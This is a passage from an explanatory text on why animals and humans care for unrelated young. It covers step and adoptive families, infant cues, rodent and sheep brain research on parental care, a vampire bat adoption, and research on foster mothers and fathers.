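The table shows average childcare scores, adjusted for factors such as distance, age and income. The first survey's scale runs from 0 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 4.

| Family tie | Grandmothers, first survey | Grandfathers, first survey | Grandmothers, second survey | Grandfathers, second survey |
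|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Adopted | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| Step | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Grandparents gave significantly less care when the tie was through a stepchild, but not when it was through adoption. The evidence on adoption is weaker in the first survey, which included only about 60 families with adopted children. In that survey, the grandmothers' score for adopted grandchildren was about halfway between their scores for biological grandchildren and step-grandchildren, and was too uncertain to distinguish from either.

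The second survey is more convincing, but the grandparents in it had adopted one of the grandchildren's parents. Many had presumably raised that son or daughter from childhood, whereas some of the stepchildren may already have been adults when their parent remarried. The survey may therefore compare long relationships with much shorter ones. Neither survey distinguished between kinds of adoption, so some of the adopted children may have been relatives or former stepchildren.

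### How step and adoptive families differ

Most adopted children are no more related to their adoptive parents than stepchildren are to their stepparents, so the lack of a genetic tie cannot by itself explain why stepchildren do worse. The two kinds of family differ in four main ways that could help explain the gap.

People adopt because they want to raise a child, whereas stepparents usually take on a child because they want to be with its parent. Daly and Wilson pointed this out themselves and did not expect adopted children to be at the same risk as stepchildren.

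**Early contact.** Many adopted children arrive young, but the average age at adoption in Finland was 3.9 years. Living with a child from birth also does not seem to guarantee attachment. In a Trinidadian village, stepfathers who had moved in while the mother was pregnant were more hostile to the child than those who had arrived later, although only a few had moved in that early.

Officials screen adopters but not stepparents. The Swedish crime figures suggest that screening matters, although recorded violence probably explains only a small part of the difference in killings.

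A stepparent joins a household where the child already has one parent, and often another elsewhere. The stepparent may feel like an unpaid babysitter, or resent the child as a reminder of the parent's former partner. Two adoptive parents usually start on equal terms because neither was already the child's parent.

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to stepfathers, but families formed through fertility treatment differ in fewer respects. The most useful comparison would be between the following groups of men.

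| Father | Genetic tie to him | Genetic tie to the mother | He sought a child | Present from birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF with the couple's own egg and sperm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donor sperm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donated embryo | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption from a stranger at age three | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepfather who moved in during the pregnancy | No | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
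| Stepfather who arrived later | No | Yes | Usually not | No |

If a man's genetic tie to the child matters, fathers in the second row should invest less than those in the first. If choice and the absence of a former partner matter more, fathers in the second row should behave much like those in the first and unlike stepfathers, even though both they and stepfathers are raising a child that is genetically only the mother's.

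Some results of this kind exist, mainly for mothers. Segal and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which mothers who had used IVF or donor sperm were warmer and more involved than mothers who had conceived naturally. Adoptive parents resembled the fertility-treatment group in overall parenting quality, though adoptive mothers were less warm than IVF mothers. In a later study of 21 families with donated embryos, parenting did not differ in quality from that in IVF families, even though neither parent was genetically related to the child. A moderate difference could go undetected in such a small sample, and the mothers had carried the children through pregnancy. Still, these results suggest that wanting a child strongly affects care and that lacking a genetic tie has at most a modest effect.

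Foster care allows another comparison, because both relatives and strangers take in children. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* cites an American sample in which children fostered with kin fared about as well as those fostered with non-kin. But an aunt who steps in during a crisis may have less money and preparation than a trained foster parent, which could hide a tendency to invest more in related children.

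The best study of adoption would start before any child arrived. It would follow couples approved to adopt and compare those who adopt with those who conceive instead, since both groups have passed the same checks and wanted a child just as much. If researchers also recorded each child's needs, age at arrival and time with the parents, any remaining difference in care would be much harder to attribute to the kind of people who adopt.

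## Which infant signals and brain systems set off care, and when parents reject strangers

Adoptive parents are not genetically related to most of the children they raise, and the capuchin monkeys were not related to the marmoset they mothered. They were probably responding to something infants have in common. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain physical features, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks, make adults want to look after an infant. He called these features the *baby schema*. But many animals ignore infants, and some kill them, so the response also depends on the state of the adult's brain.

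### Infant faces

Lorenz judged the features by eye. According to *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (2024), later researchers asked people to rate photographs of infants and measured 14 features of each face. The infants that people found cute tended to have large eyes, a large forehead, and short, narrow features.

Those infants may also have differed in other ways, so Glocker and colleagues edited photographs to make more and less infantile versions of the same baby, changing the width of the face, the length of the forehead, and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth. The 122 student participants rated the more infantile versions as cuter and felt more motivated to look after them. This is good evidence that the features themselves matter, but saying that one would like to care for a baby in a photograph takes no effort.

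The response starts early in life and extends to other species. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) altered pictures of people, dogs and cats in the same way. The changes affected which faces children aged three to six found cute and where they looked.

The brain's response to an infant's face may also be very fast. *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct* (2008) recorded the magnetic fields produced by adults' brain activity as they looked at unfamiliar infant and adult faces, matched for attractiveness, emotion, size and brightness. About 130 milliseconds after a face appeared, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in reward, responded differently to infant and adult faces. In an area that specialises in faces, the difference appeared only at about 165 milliseconds. If this is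 right, an infant's face starts to affect the reward system before the viewer has had time to think about whose child it is.

*Selective attenuation of neural responses to own infant's face in early motherhood* (2026) casts some doubt on that result. It recorded 16 first-time mothers as they looked at their own infant, an unfamiliar infant and an unfamiliar adult. Their early orbitofrontal activity, at about 140 milliseconds, was much the same for all three. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the sample is small and the two studies analysed their recordings differently, but the early response may not be as general as it seemed. A later response, which reflects motivated attention, was at first stronger for the mother's own infant. By the second session, in early toddlerhood, the response to her own infant was no stronger than the response to the other faces.

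### Cries and smells

Infants cry when they are alone, uncomfortable, hurt or in danger, so cries are one of the main ways that adults learn an infant is helpless, even when the infant is out of sight. *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response* (2021) reports that infants' distress cries tend to be loud and high, with a simple shape, across many vertebrates. This may be because infants have little control over their vocal folds. If cries are alike across species, a parent that responds to its own infant's cry may also respond to the cries of other species' infants.

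Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede tested this in a 2014 study of wild deer on a ranch in southern Alberta. Science News' *Mama deer respond to the cries of human babies* describes how a researcher crawled through vegetation to place a speaker 100 to 200 metres upwind of a mule deer mother. The speaker played distress calls of young marmots, fur seals, sea lions, cats, dogs, bats, humans and several hoofed species. If a call was outside the pitch range of mule deer fawns, the researchers also played a version shifted into that range. Observers watched from at least 500 metres away.

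The mothers came within 10 metres of the speaker when it played the calls of infant fur seals, marmots, cats and hoofed animals at the pitch of a fawn's, and within 25 metres for those of infant sea lions, bats and humans. They did not approach for birdsong, predator sounds, or the calls of young marmots and elands at their natural pitch. White-tailed deer also approached calls at the pitch of their own newborns'. The response therefore seems to depend on pitch and on features that infant cries share, and hardly at all on the infant's species.

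The University of Winnipeg's *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant cries* suggests that this sensitivity helps explain why animals sometimes adopt infants of other species. It could explain why a mother first approaches, but a mother that approaches a speaker may not nurse a strange infant. Deer mothers defend fawns fiercely against predators, and *Vocal mother-offspring communication in guinea pigs* notes that they approached playbacks of fawn calls aggressively even when their own fawn was with them, so they may have come to fight a predator rather than to comfort an infant.

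In the guinea pig study, mothers responded more selectively. Those with large litters stopped nursing and went towards a speaker playing a pup's separation call. Those with small litters mostly stayed where they were, presumably because they could tell that none of their pups was missing. Guinea pig mothers can recognise their own pups' calls, yet many still responded to a stranger's. As in the acceptance rule for mistaken care, a mother probably loses less by responding to a false alarm than by ignoring her own pup.

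Smell works at closer range. Rat pups produce a compound that makes their mother lick them, and they need the licking to empty their bowels and bladder. *Breastfeeding, bonding, and olfaction* (2025) reports that new human mothers find the smell of a newborn attractive, and that it activates brain areas involved in reward, especially if the baby is their own.

### From pup to parental care in the rodent brain

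Most of what researchers know about the brain's part in care comes from mice and rats. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, review this work and describe a network with no single parenting centre. In outline, it works like this:

1. The adult detects the pup. Ultrasonic calls and airborne smells help it find the pup, and then touch and chemicals on the pup's body become important. Losing one sense makes little difference to a mother rat, but losing two or more severely impairs her care.
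2. The amygdala and the nearby bed nucleus of the stria terminalis receive these signals and help to turn them into an urge to approach, avoid or attack.
3. The *medial preoptic area*, a small region of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, starts and organises care.
4. Through its links to the dopamine system, the preoptic area is thought to make pups rewarding.
5. The periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain, helps to turn the urge into actions such as grooming and retrieving.

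Female rats with damage to the medial preoptic area stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they still move and perceive normally. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep.

Pups can be so rewarding that female rats sometimes press a lever more often for them than for cocaine. In virgin female mice, dopamine cells are most active when the mouse touches a pup, and their activity falls as she gets better at retrieving pups. When researchers silenced these cells during contact, the mice were later worse at retrieving. Dopamine therefore seems to help a carer learn, as well as making the pup attractive.

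The same infant signals can lead to attack. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found that virgin males with a genetic defect in vomeronasal sensing, which detects chemicals mainly through contact, cared for pups instead. These males must have had a working circuit for care without ever having been fathers.

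### Switching care on and off

Researchers can find out what particular cells do by making them sensitive to light, then switching them on or off through an optical fibre in the brain. Much of this work concerns preoptic cells that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. According to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (2024), destroying these cells severely impairs care in both sexes, and stimulating them stops virgin males from killing pups.

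Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, showed that different connections of these cells control different parts of care:

- **Grooming.** When the researchers switched on the connection to the periaqueductal gray, virgin mice of both sexes groomed pups more and fewer males attacked them. When they switched it off in females, the females groomed less.
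- **Effort.** Switching on the connection to the reward system made mice climb a barrier more often to reach pups. Switching it off in females made them climb it less often.
- **Other company.** Switching on the connection to the amygdala did not change how mice treated pups, but it made males less aggressive towards other males.

The males that climbed the barrier still attacked the pups when they reached them. So, at least in mice, a strong drive to reach an infant is separate from the tendency to treat it well. Something similar might explain why the spider monkeys injured an infant howler monkey while fighting over it, although nobody has examined their brains.

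Other cells suppress care. Female mice that have not yet given birth often kill other females' pups, and in 2023 Long Mei and colleagues studied the role of one part of the bed nucleus in this behaviour. NYU Langone Health reports that blocking this region prevented infanticide nearly every time. When the researchers activated it, even mothers attacked within a second and killed pups in nearly all trials. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* (2024) adds that maternal behaviour returned to normal once the stimulation stopped. This region and the preoptic area inhibit each other, and the balance between them shifts from attack to care after a female first gives birth.

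Preventing attack does not necessarily produce care. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (2021) describes another group of cells in the hypothalamus. When researchers silenced these cells in virgin males, fewer of the males attacked pups, and the effect lasted into the next day, but the males did not become more parental. Activating the cells in virgin females disrupted their care of pups.

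### What shifts the balance

Jamieson and Kohl conclude that juveniles, virgins, mothers and fathers all have much the same circuit, and that hormones, experience and circumstances determine how it responds. This makes care for strangers' young much easier to explain, because an animal doesn't need a separate adoption system, or even to have given birth, to behave like a parent. Young mice of both sexes, for example, start caring for pups at about two weeks old.

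Recent experiments have identified some of the influences:

- Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found cells that are active only in nursing mothers and strengthen the response of the preoptic care cells. Stimulating them made virgin females care more. Androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, changed the preoptic cells in a way that promoted attack.
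- Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, traced part of the change at birth to two sets of serotonin cells. One promotes care in mothers through the preoptic area, and the other discourages virgins from interacting with pups through the bed nucleus.
- *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) studied African striped mice, whose males naturally help to raise young. Males that lived alone after weaning gave more care, while those in denser groups killed more infants. Activity in the preoptic area varied with their behaviour.
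- Hunger can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, but it does not make them attack if they are already used to pups.

The striped mice fit the idea that animals should be warier of infants where strangers' young are common. But crowding also increases competition for food and mates, which could favour infanticide by itself.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people. Infant cues activate parts of the reward system in human mothers too, often more strongly when the infant is their own. Humans have the preoptic area and the bed nucleus, but Dayu Lin, the senior researcher on the infanticide study, cautions that it is unclear whether these regions have the same functions in people as in rodents.

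### How a ewe comes to accept only her own lamb

Mother mice and rats usually go on accepting strange pups. A ewe starts out just as willing but becomes selective within hours.

The smell of amniotic fluid repels a ewe throughout pregnancy. Around the time of birth it becomes very attractive, which draws her to the newborn lamb covered in it. At this stage she is attracted to any newborn. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved* (Keller and Lévy, 2012) describes experiments in which ewes giving birth preferred a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one. When researchers washed newborn lambs, many ewes, especially first-time mothers, failed to care for them normally.

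Birth sets off the change. As the lamb stretches the vagina and cervix, the ewe's brain releases oxytocin, a hormone that also drives contractions and the release of milk. Oestrogens from late pregnancy prepare the brain to respond. In rats and sheep, oxytocin given directly to the brain promotes maternal behaviour, and blocking oxytocin delays it. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slow to start caring for pups but show only subtle problems afterwards, so the hormone seems to matter more for starting care than for continuing it.

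While the ewe licks her lamb, she learns its individual smell. During pregnancy, none of the cells researchers recorded in the ewe's olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, responded to lamb odours. After birth many did, and a few responded mainly to the familiar lamb. The learning depends partly on a surge of noradrenaline, a chemical that makes these cells more responsive. When researchers blocked it, fewer ewes learned their lamb's smell, but the ewes still cared for their lambs.

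*Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals* reports that a ewe takes two to four hours to bond with her lamb, after which she rejects all others. *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* tested 21 ewes about two hours after birth. Experienced mothers behaved aggressively towards a strange lamb 3.4 times on average, compared with 0.08 times towards their own. Experienced and first-time mothers accepted their own lamb at the udder 1.7 times and the stranger 0.4 times, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Ewes can recognise their lambs by smell only within about 25 centimetres, but by about 12 hours after birth they can also recognise them from a distance by sight and sound.

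A ewe that cannot smell, or cannot form a memory of her own lamb's smell, will nurse any lamb. Terrazas, Nowak and colleagues compared 19 normal ewes, which nursed only their own lambs, with 24 that had no sense of smell and nursed strangers as well. In another experiment, researchers anaesthetised either of two parts of the amygdala during the first eight hours after the ewes gave birth. These ewes never learned to tell their own lamb from a stranger and let both suckle. So a ewe's selectivity is a separate process from her urge to care, and it restricts that urge to one or two lambs.

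Lambs also bond with their mothers. In *Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother*, Nowak, Lévy and colleagues (2021) covered some ewes' udders for the first two, four or six hours after birth. At 12 hours old, lambs that could suckle from birth preferred their mother to another ewe. Lambs that had to wait, even for only two hours, did not yet prefer her, but they did by the third day.

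### How shepherds foster lambs

Shepherds often need to find a new mother for an orphaned lamb or a spare triplet. The best time is when a ewe has just given birth, before she becomes selective. *Interactions with the young down-regulate adult olfactory neurogenesis* (2014) cites earlier studies in which adoption at birth did not harm the bond between ewe and lamb. A shepherd can rub the orphan with the ewe's birth fluids so it smells like a lamb she has just delivered.

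Once a ewe has learned her own lamb's smell, she tends to reject other lambs, and a shepherd who wants her to foster an orphan has to overcome this. If her own lamb has died, shepherds traditionally dress the orphan in the dead lamb's skin. They may instead restrain the ewe so that the orphan can suckle until she accepts it. Stimulating her vagina and cervix by hand can also help, because it imitates a second birth and can make her receptive again.

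Artificial smells have been less successful. Burger and colleagues identified 133 volatile compounds in the wool of Döhne Merino lambs, then dressed strange lambs in jackets sprayed with synthetic mixtures made to match the scent of the ewes' own lambs, but the ewes still rejected them. The mixtures may have lacked something important, or the ewes may have still smelled the strange lamb itself.

A ewe accepts an orphan dressed in her dead lamb's skin because it has the smell she learned, so even her selective care depends on a sign of kinship rather than actual kinship.

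### Why some mothers are selective and others are not

Nowak and colleagues report that mutual bonds are more likely in species that raise only one or two young at a time, whose young are highly mobile, and whose mothers run a high risk of caring for the wrong infant. A lamb can stand and follow its mother about half an hour after birth. In a flock where many ewes give birth around the same time, it could easily end up beside the wrong ewe. A ewe that nursed every lamb that approached might have little milk left for her own.

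Newborn mice and rats can barely move, so their mother can treat the pups in her nest as her own instead of learning each one's smell. As a result, she also cares for another female's pups when researchers put them there.

Selection therefore seems to have made parents more selective about which young they care for where mix-ups are common and harmful, and left them less selective where mix-ups are rare. The evidence for this comes from comparing species that also differ in litter size. Sheep usually have one or two lambs, while mice and rats have large litters, so a ewe loses more by each mistake. Sheep may be selective because their young wander, because each mistake does more harm, or both. Species such as guinea pigs, which have litters of young that can walk soon after birth, could help to separate the two explanations.

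An animal can also be more selective at one stage of care than at another. A mother deer hides her fawn and does not know exactly where it is, so if she waited to be sure that a cry was her own fawn's, she might arrive too late. It makes sense for her to respond to almost any similar cry, even if she is much more selective about which fawn she nurses.

Unlike lambs, human newborns cannot wander off, and for most of human history their mothers would have carried them. Mix-ups must have been rare, so mothers would have been under little selection to reject other babies. Human mothers quickly learn to recognise their own baby's smell, and they often respond more strongly to their own infant than to others. But unlike a ewe, a woman who has bonded with one baby can still feed, comfort or adopt another.

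## How contact and experience attach carers to unrelated young

A ewe will usually accept a lamb only if she has just given birth, but many adopters have not been pregnant for years, or ever. In 1967 the American psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that rats can start caring for pups without the hormones of pregnancy if they spend enough time with them, a process biologists call *sensitization*. He kept virgin females with young pups around the clock, replacing the pups every day because virgins have no milk to feed them. After several days the females began to retrieve the pups, lick them and crouch over them as if to nurse. Males did the same, as did females whose ovaries or pituitary gland Rosenblatt had removed.

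### Why rats need about a week

*Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* puts the usual delay at six to eight days, with a range of two to 11. Moltz, Lubin and colleagues (1970) note in *Hormonal induction of maternal behavior in the ovariectomized nulliparous rat* that mothers, by contrast, respond as soon as the pups emerge from the birth canal.

Virgin rats avoid pups at first and seem to need time to overcome this aversion. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* suggests that the avoidance evolved because a rat that is not a mother cannot be sure the pups are its relatives. The delay before virgins start caring for pups ranges from about one day in 20-day-old females to seven days in adult males. Young females may be so quick because the pups they meet in the wild are often their mother's next litter.

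In male mice, mating can trigger care in place of contact with pups. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that more than 90 percent of males kill pups they meet one to four days after mating with any female, but 80 to 90 percent of those males later care for pups. Unlike sensitization, this change depends on a rough sign of kinship, because a male that mated some time ago may well be a father.

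However, contact does not always make virgins maternal. In the study of the ventral tegmental area, virgins that had lived with pups since the pups were born still showed no maternal behaviour eight or nine days later. This may be because those pups were growing up, whereas Rosenblatt's virgins got young ones every day. Many virgin rats also kill newborns before contact can have any effect. Most sensitization experiments used pups that were two to ten days old, which virgins tend to ignore or avoid.

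### How mice learn to retrieve pups

Mice learn faster. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, ten virgin females took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day but 73 seconds on the third, about as fast as mothers. Foster mothers were as quick as biological mothers from the start.

In 2015 Marlin, Mitre and colleagues tested whether oxytocin speeds up this learning (*Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*). They housed virgins that did not retrieve pups with a mother and her litter, and injected some with oxytocin and others with saline. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 virgins given oxytocin had retrieved a pup at least once, compared with 6 of the 27 given saline. Most of the saline group needed at least two days. Virgins that lived alone and met pups only in tests learned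 more slowly, but oxytocin helped them too. After six days, 9 of the 19 given oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 2 of the 16 not given it.

Oxytocin seems to work partly by changing how the brain responds to the ultrasonic distress calls that pups make outside the nest. Cells in the left auditory cortex responded strongly and reliably to these calls in mothers and experienced virgins but not in inexperienced virgins, although all three groups responded about equally to pure tones. When the researchers infused oxytocin into this area alone, 12 of 16 virgins retrieved a pup within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 controls. *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* reports a similar effect when researchers used light to release oxytocin in the same area.

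Once a mouse has learned to retrieve pups, she no longer seems to need oxytocin to do it. When Marlin and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex of experienced mice, all of them kept retrieving. Silencing the area altogether, however, cut their success rate from 97 to 49 percent. Mothers show a similar pattern. Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) write in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* that mouse mothers without oxytocin receptors abandon their first litters, probably because their brains fail to switch from aversion to attraction toward pups.

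Virgin mice also learn from mothers. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed cages continuously for days and found that virgins began to retrieve pups sooner if the mother was there too. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back to it. Mothers did this hundreds of times, but rarely when there were no pups.

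To find out whether watching was enough, the researchers let other virgins see a mother retrieve pups ten times a day for four days. They tested each virgin without the mother about half an hour after each session.

| What the virgin experienced | Virgins that retrieved a pup at least once |
|---|---|
| No barrier between her and the mother | 11 of 15 |
| A clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
| An opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
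| A clear barrier, but she had no oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

The difference between the clear and opaque barriers is large, although a single retrieval in four days is an easy standard to meet. The result for virgins without oxytocin receptors is less certain, because 3 of 10 is not clearly different from 12 of 19. A better comparison comes from virgins that received an infusion into the left auditory cortex before watching through a clear barrier. Only 2 of 10 learned to retrieve after a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors, compared with 7 of 9 after saline.

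Most of these mice came from one inbred strain, whose members are almost genetically identical. Wild mice might not learn as readily to care for pups that are genetically different from them.

### An adoption between vampire bats

Vampire bats choose their partners. In a captive colony in Panama, Razik and colleagues made a nearly complete record of how one adult came to adopt another's pup. They had caught the two females, Lilith and BD, 340 kilometres apart, so the bats were unrelated and had not met before captivity.

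- **5 July 2019.** BD joined the colony, where Lilith was already pregnant. BD showed no sign of pregnancy or of producing milk. Over the next eight weeks the two groomed each other more and more, and about equally. BD also became the bat that most often fed Lilith, by regurgitating blood.
- **9 August.** Lilith gave birth to a daughter. As she groomed and fed the pup less, BD did so more, and seems to have begun nursing it.
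- **28 August.** Lilith died, probably of a gastrointestinal illness. The researchers confirmed that day that BD was producing milk.
- **14 October.** The study ended, with BD still nursing the pup.

After Lilith's death, BD increased her grooming and feeding of the pup more than any of the other 20 adult females. She groomed it for an average of 52 seconds an hour, and no other young bat for more than four. She was not unusually generous in general, since she ranked fifth among the females for grooming and feeding other adults, and lower after Lilith died.

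BD may have cared for the pup because it was Lilith's, or because she had spent almost three weeks near it. As with familiarity in ape adoption, the two explanations are hard to separate. Adoption does not require friendship with the mother. In an older captive colony, unfamiliar females adopted newly caught pups whose mothers had died on the way to the laboratory. A good test would be whether the mother's closest partner adopts an orphan even when another female has spent as much time with it.

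Captivity may also have made adoption more likely. BD and the only other female that noticeably increased her grooming of the orphan had both already spent almost two years in a laboratory. In more than 400 hours of watching wild vampire bats, the biologist Gerald Wilkinson never saw a female nurse another's pup, but wild orphans are rare, so he may have had little chance to see an adoption. If wild females do adopt, it probably sets back their own reproduction considerably, since vampire bats can breed all year and a pup depends on milk for about nine months.

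### Foster mothers

Bick, Dozier and colleagues (2013), in *Foster Mother–Infant Bonding*, studied 43 foster mothers and their foster infants, who were eight and a half months old on average. They saw each pair within two months of the infant's arrival and again about three and a half months later. Each time, they measured how much oxytocin in the mother's urine changed while she cuddled the infant for half an hour. They also rated her delight during play, interviewed her about her commitment and, while she looked at photographs of her foster infant and other infants, recorded a brain response that reflects motivated attention.

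At the first stage, the mothers' brains already responded more strongly to the foster infant than to other infants. Mothers whose oxytocin rose more during the cuddle took more delight in the infant at both stages. At first, they also responded more strongly to infants' faces in general. Later, a larger rise in oxytocin was associated with a stronger response only to the foster infant, which Bick and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of a bond forming.

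This is weak evidence of a change in the mothers. The correlations changed, but the average extra response to the foster infant barely rose. Cuddling did not raise oxytocin on average, and a mother's change in oxytocin at the first stage did not predict her change at the second. Oxytocin in urine may also be a poor measure of oxytocin in the brain.

Commitment is closer to what people usually mean by attachment. The interview used to measure it, which Bates and Dozier describe in *“This Is My Baby Interview” and Coding Manual*, assesses whether a mother thinks of the child as her own or more as a visitor or a source of income. In the study by Bick and colleagues, commitment had no clear link with oxytocin, and the average commitment score rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5. Ten infants had left their foster homes by the second measurement, but their foster mothers' initial scores did not differ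 significantly from the others', so dropout probably explains little of the rise. However, some mothers may have become more committed because they grew more confident that the child would stay.

*This Is My Child* (Dozier and Lindhiem, 2006) studied 84 pairs of foster mothers and children and found that mothers were more committed to children who had arrived younger. More committed mothers were more likely to adopt the child or keep it long-term. Mothers who had fostered the most children were the least committed to their current one. Perhaps each departure makes a foster mother more guarded, or perhaps women who see fostering as temporary take in more children.

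### Fathers who do most of the childcare

Men cannot become pregnant, so changes in a father's brain must have some other cause. In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014) scanned 89 first-time parents as they responded to infant stimuli. The parents were mothers who did most of the childcare, fathers who helped such mothers, and gay fathers raising an infant without a mother.

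The gay fathers' amygdala was about as active as the mothers'. Like the other fathers, they also had high activity in the superior temporal sulcus, which helps people understand others. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on direct childcare had stronger connections between the two areas. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* reports that the biological and adoptive gay fathers did not differ in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity. This suggests that a genetic tie is not necessary for a parental brain response, although a modest difference could go undetected in groups this small.

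The link with childcare time is only a correlation. Childcare may strengthen the connections, but men whose brains already respond strongly to infants may choose to do more of it. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* notes that few other researchers have used this design.

Repeated scans of the same men are better evidence of change. In *Neural plasticity in fathers of human infants*, Kim, Rigo and colleagues scanned 16 biological fathers in the first weeks after the birth and again at about three to four months. According to *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, grey matter increased in some areas, including the hypothalamus and amygdala, and decreased in others, such as the insula. Childcare could have caused these changes, but so could lost sleep or new worries. Repeating the study with adoptive fathers, starting before the child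 arrives, would be very useful.

### Whether caring produces love

The American psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that people's love for children is more a result of caring for them than the reason for it. If so, attachment to an unrelated child is not very puzzling, because anyone who does the work of a parent will tend to develop a parent's feelings. A correlation between care and love would not be enough to establish the claim, since love also leads people to provide more care.

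| Carers | What the researchers compared | Did they control the contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin rats and mice | The same animals before and after contact with pups | Yes |
| BD, the vampire bat | Her care before and after the mother's death | No |
| Foster mothers in Bick and colleagues | The same women about one and five months after the infant arrived | No |
| Fathers in Abraham and colleagues | Different men, once each | No |
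| Fathers in Kim and colleagues | The same men twice after the birth | No |

Only the rodent experiments clearly show that contact causes care, and even they do not quite test Gopnik's claim. Rosenblatt's rats spent days near the pups before they began caring for them, so the contact, rather than the caring, may have changed the rats. Rats that retrieve pups also may not love them in any human sense. The rise in foster mothers' commitment fits Gopnik's claim better, but it has other explanations.

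Stepfathers are a difficulty for Gopnik's view. Many live with a child for years without becoming as attached as a birth father, and in the Trinidadian village those who moved in before the birth were more hostile. Gopnik could reply that a man who merely lives with a child may do little of the caring. That is reasonable, but researchers would then need to test the effect of care separately from the effect of living together. They could compare fathers whose children were born just before and just after a reform that gave fathers more parental leave, since neither group chose how much leave was on offer.

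### Bonding with one unrelated infant and caring about all infants

A carer can come to treat one particular unrelated infant as its own, or can become more caring towards infants in general. There is much better evidence that contact creates bonds with particular infants than that it makes carers more caring overall. The bat BD nursed the orphan and largely ignored the other young bats. Within two months, foster mothers responded more strongly to their own foster infant than to other infants. Adoptive parents raise unrelated children to adulthood.

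The main evidence that experience can make a carer more responsive to infants in general comes from rats and mice. Rosenblatt gave virgin rats different pups every day, so what they learned cannot have depended on recognizing a particular pup. But rats and mice do not normally form selective bonds with particular pups, so they are a poor guide to species that do. Experience makes ewes, for example, less willing to accept other lambs.

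There is little sign that people who bond with one baby come to care much more about other babies, though they do not reject them. The review of fatherhood reports that several brain areas respond more strongly in fathers to their own infant than to an unfamiliar one. If care for each child carried over to the next, the foster mothers who had cared for the most children should have been the most committed, but they were the least. A study would settle the matter if it measured how people respond to unfamiliar infants before they became parents and again a year later.

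### Whether parental care is the root of sympathy

Some psychologists think parental care also explains sympathy for adult strangers. Daniel Batson, an American social psychologist, argues that people can feel real concern for someone in need, and that this concern probably grew out of the tenderness parents feel for their children. He thinks human intelligence allowed people to extend it to anyone they can see as needing care.

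Batson's best-known experiments tested whether the concern is real. In 1981 he and his colleagues had students watch a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Among students who were free to leave, 91 percent of those who believed Elaine was similar to them volunteered, compared with 18 percent of those who believed she was different. If the students who thought she was similar had only wanted to stop feeling upset, most should have left. But the experiment increased sympathy by making Elaine seem similar, which has no obvious connection with parenting.

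Batson and colleagues later compared the two possible sources of sympathy. Students read about a fellow student, a child, a dog or a puppy recovering from the same injury, and felt the least sympathy for the fellow student. Similarity cannot explain that result, but the students may have thought that a child or an animal was more helpless. David Lishner and colleagues found in 2008 that adults in need also arouse more sympathy if they have infant-like features, which is harder to explain by helplessness.

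The psychologist Stephanie Preston proposes that the urge to rush to a stranger's aid evolved from the urge to retrieve a pup. She cites an old experiment in which mother rats pressed a bar that delivered pups, and one retrieved hundreds in three hours. If she is right, people should help most readily when the victim is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate danger, and when the helper knows what to do. In a brain-scanning study, Preston and colleagues found that people donated more to victims who were very young and needed immediate help.

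These experiments show that infant-like need increases sympathy, but they do not show that sympathy began with parenting. An animal that evolved to help relatives or allies might also respond most to the helpless, because they gain the most from help. Comparisons between species provide more direct evidence. The group-service experiment, in which primates could deliver food to others, found more helping in species that share infant care, though many of the helpers were feeding relatives.

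Vampire bats may be the clearest example of parental behaviour extending to adults. Mothers regurgitate blood for their pups, and Razik and colleagues think food sharing between unrelated adults probably evolved from this. But the bats mainly feed particular partners, as BD fed Lilith, rather than everyone in the colony. So even if sympathy evolved from parental care, people would not necessarily feel it for everyone or become kinder to strangers by raising a child.

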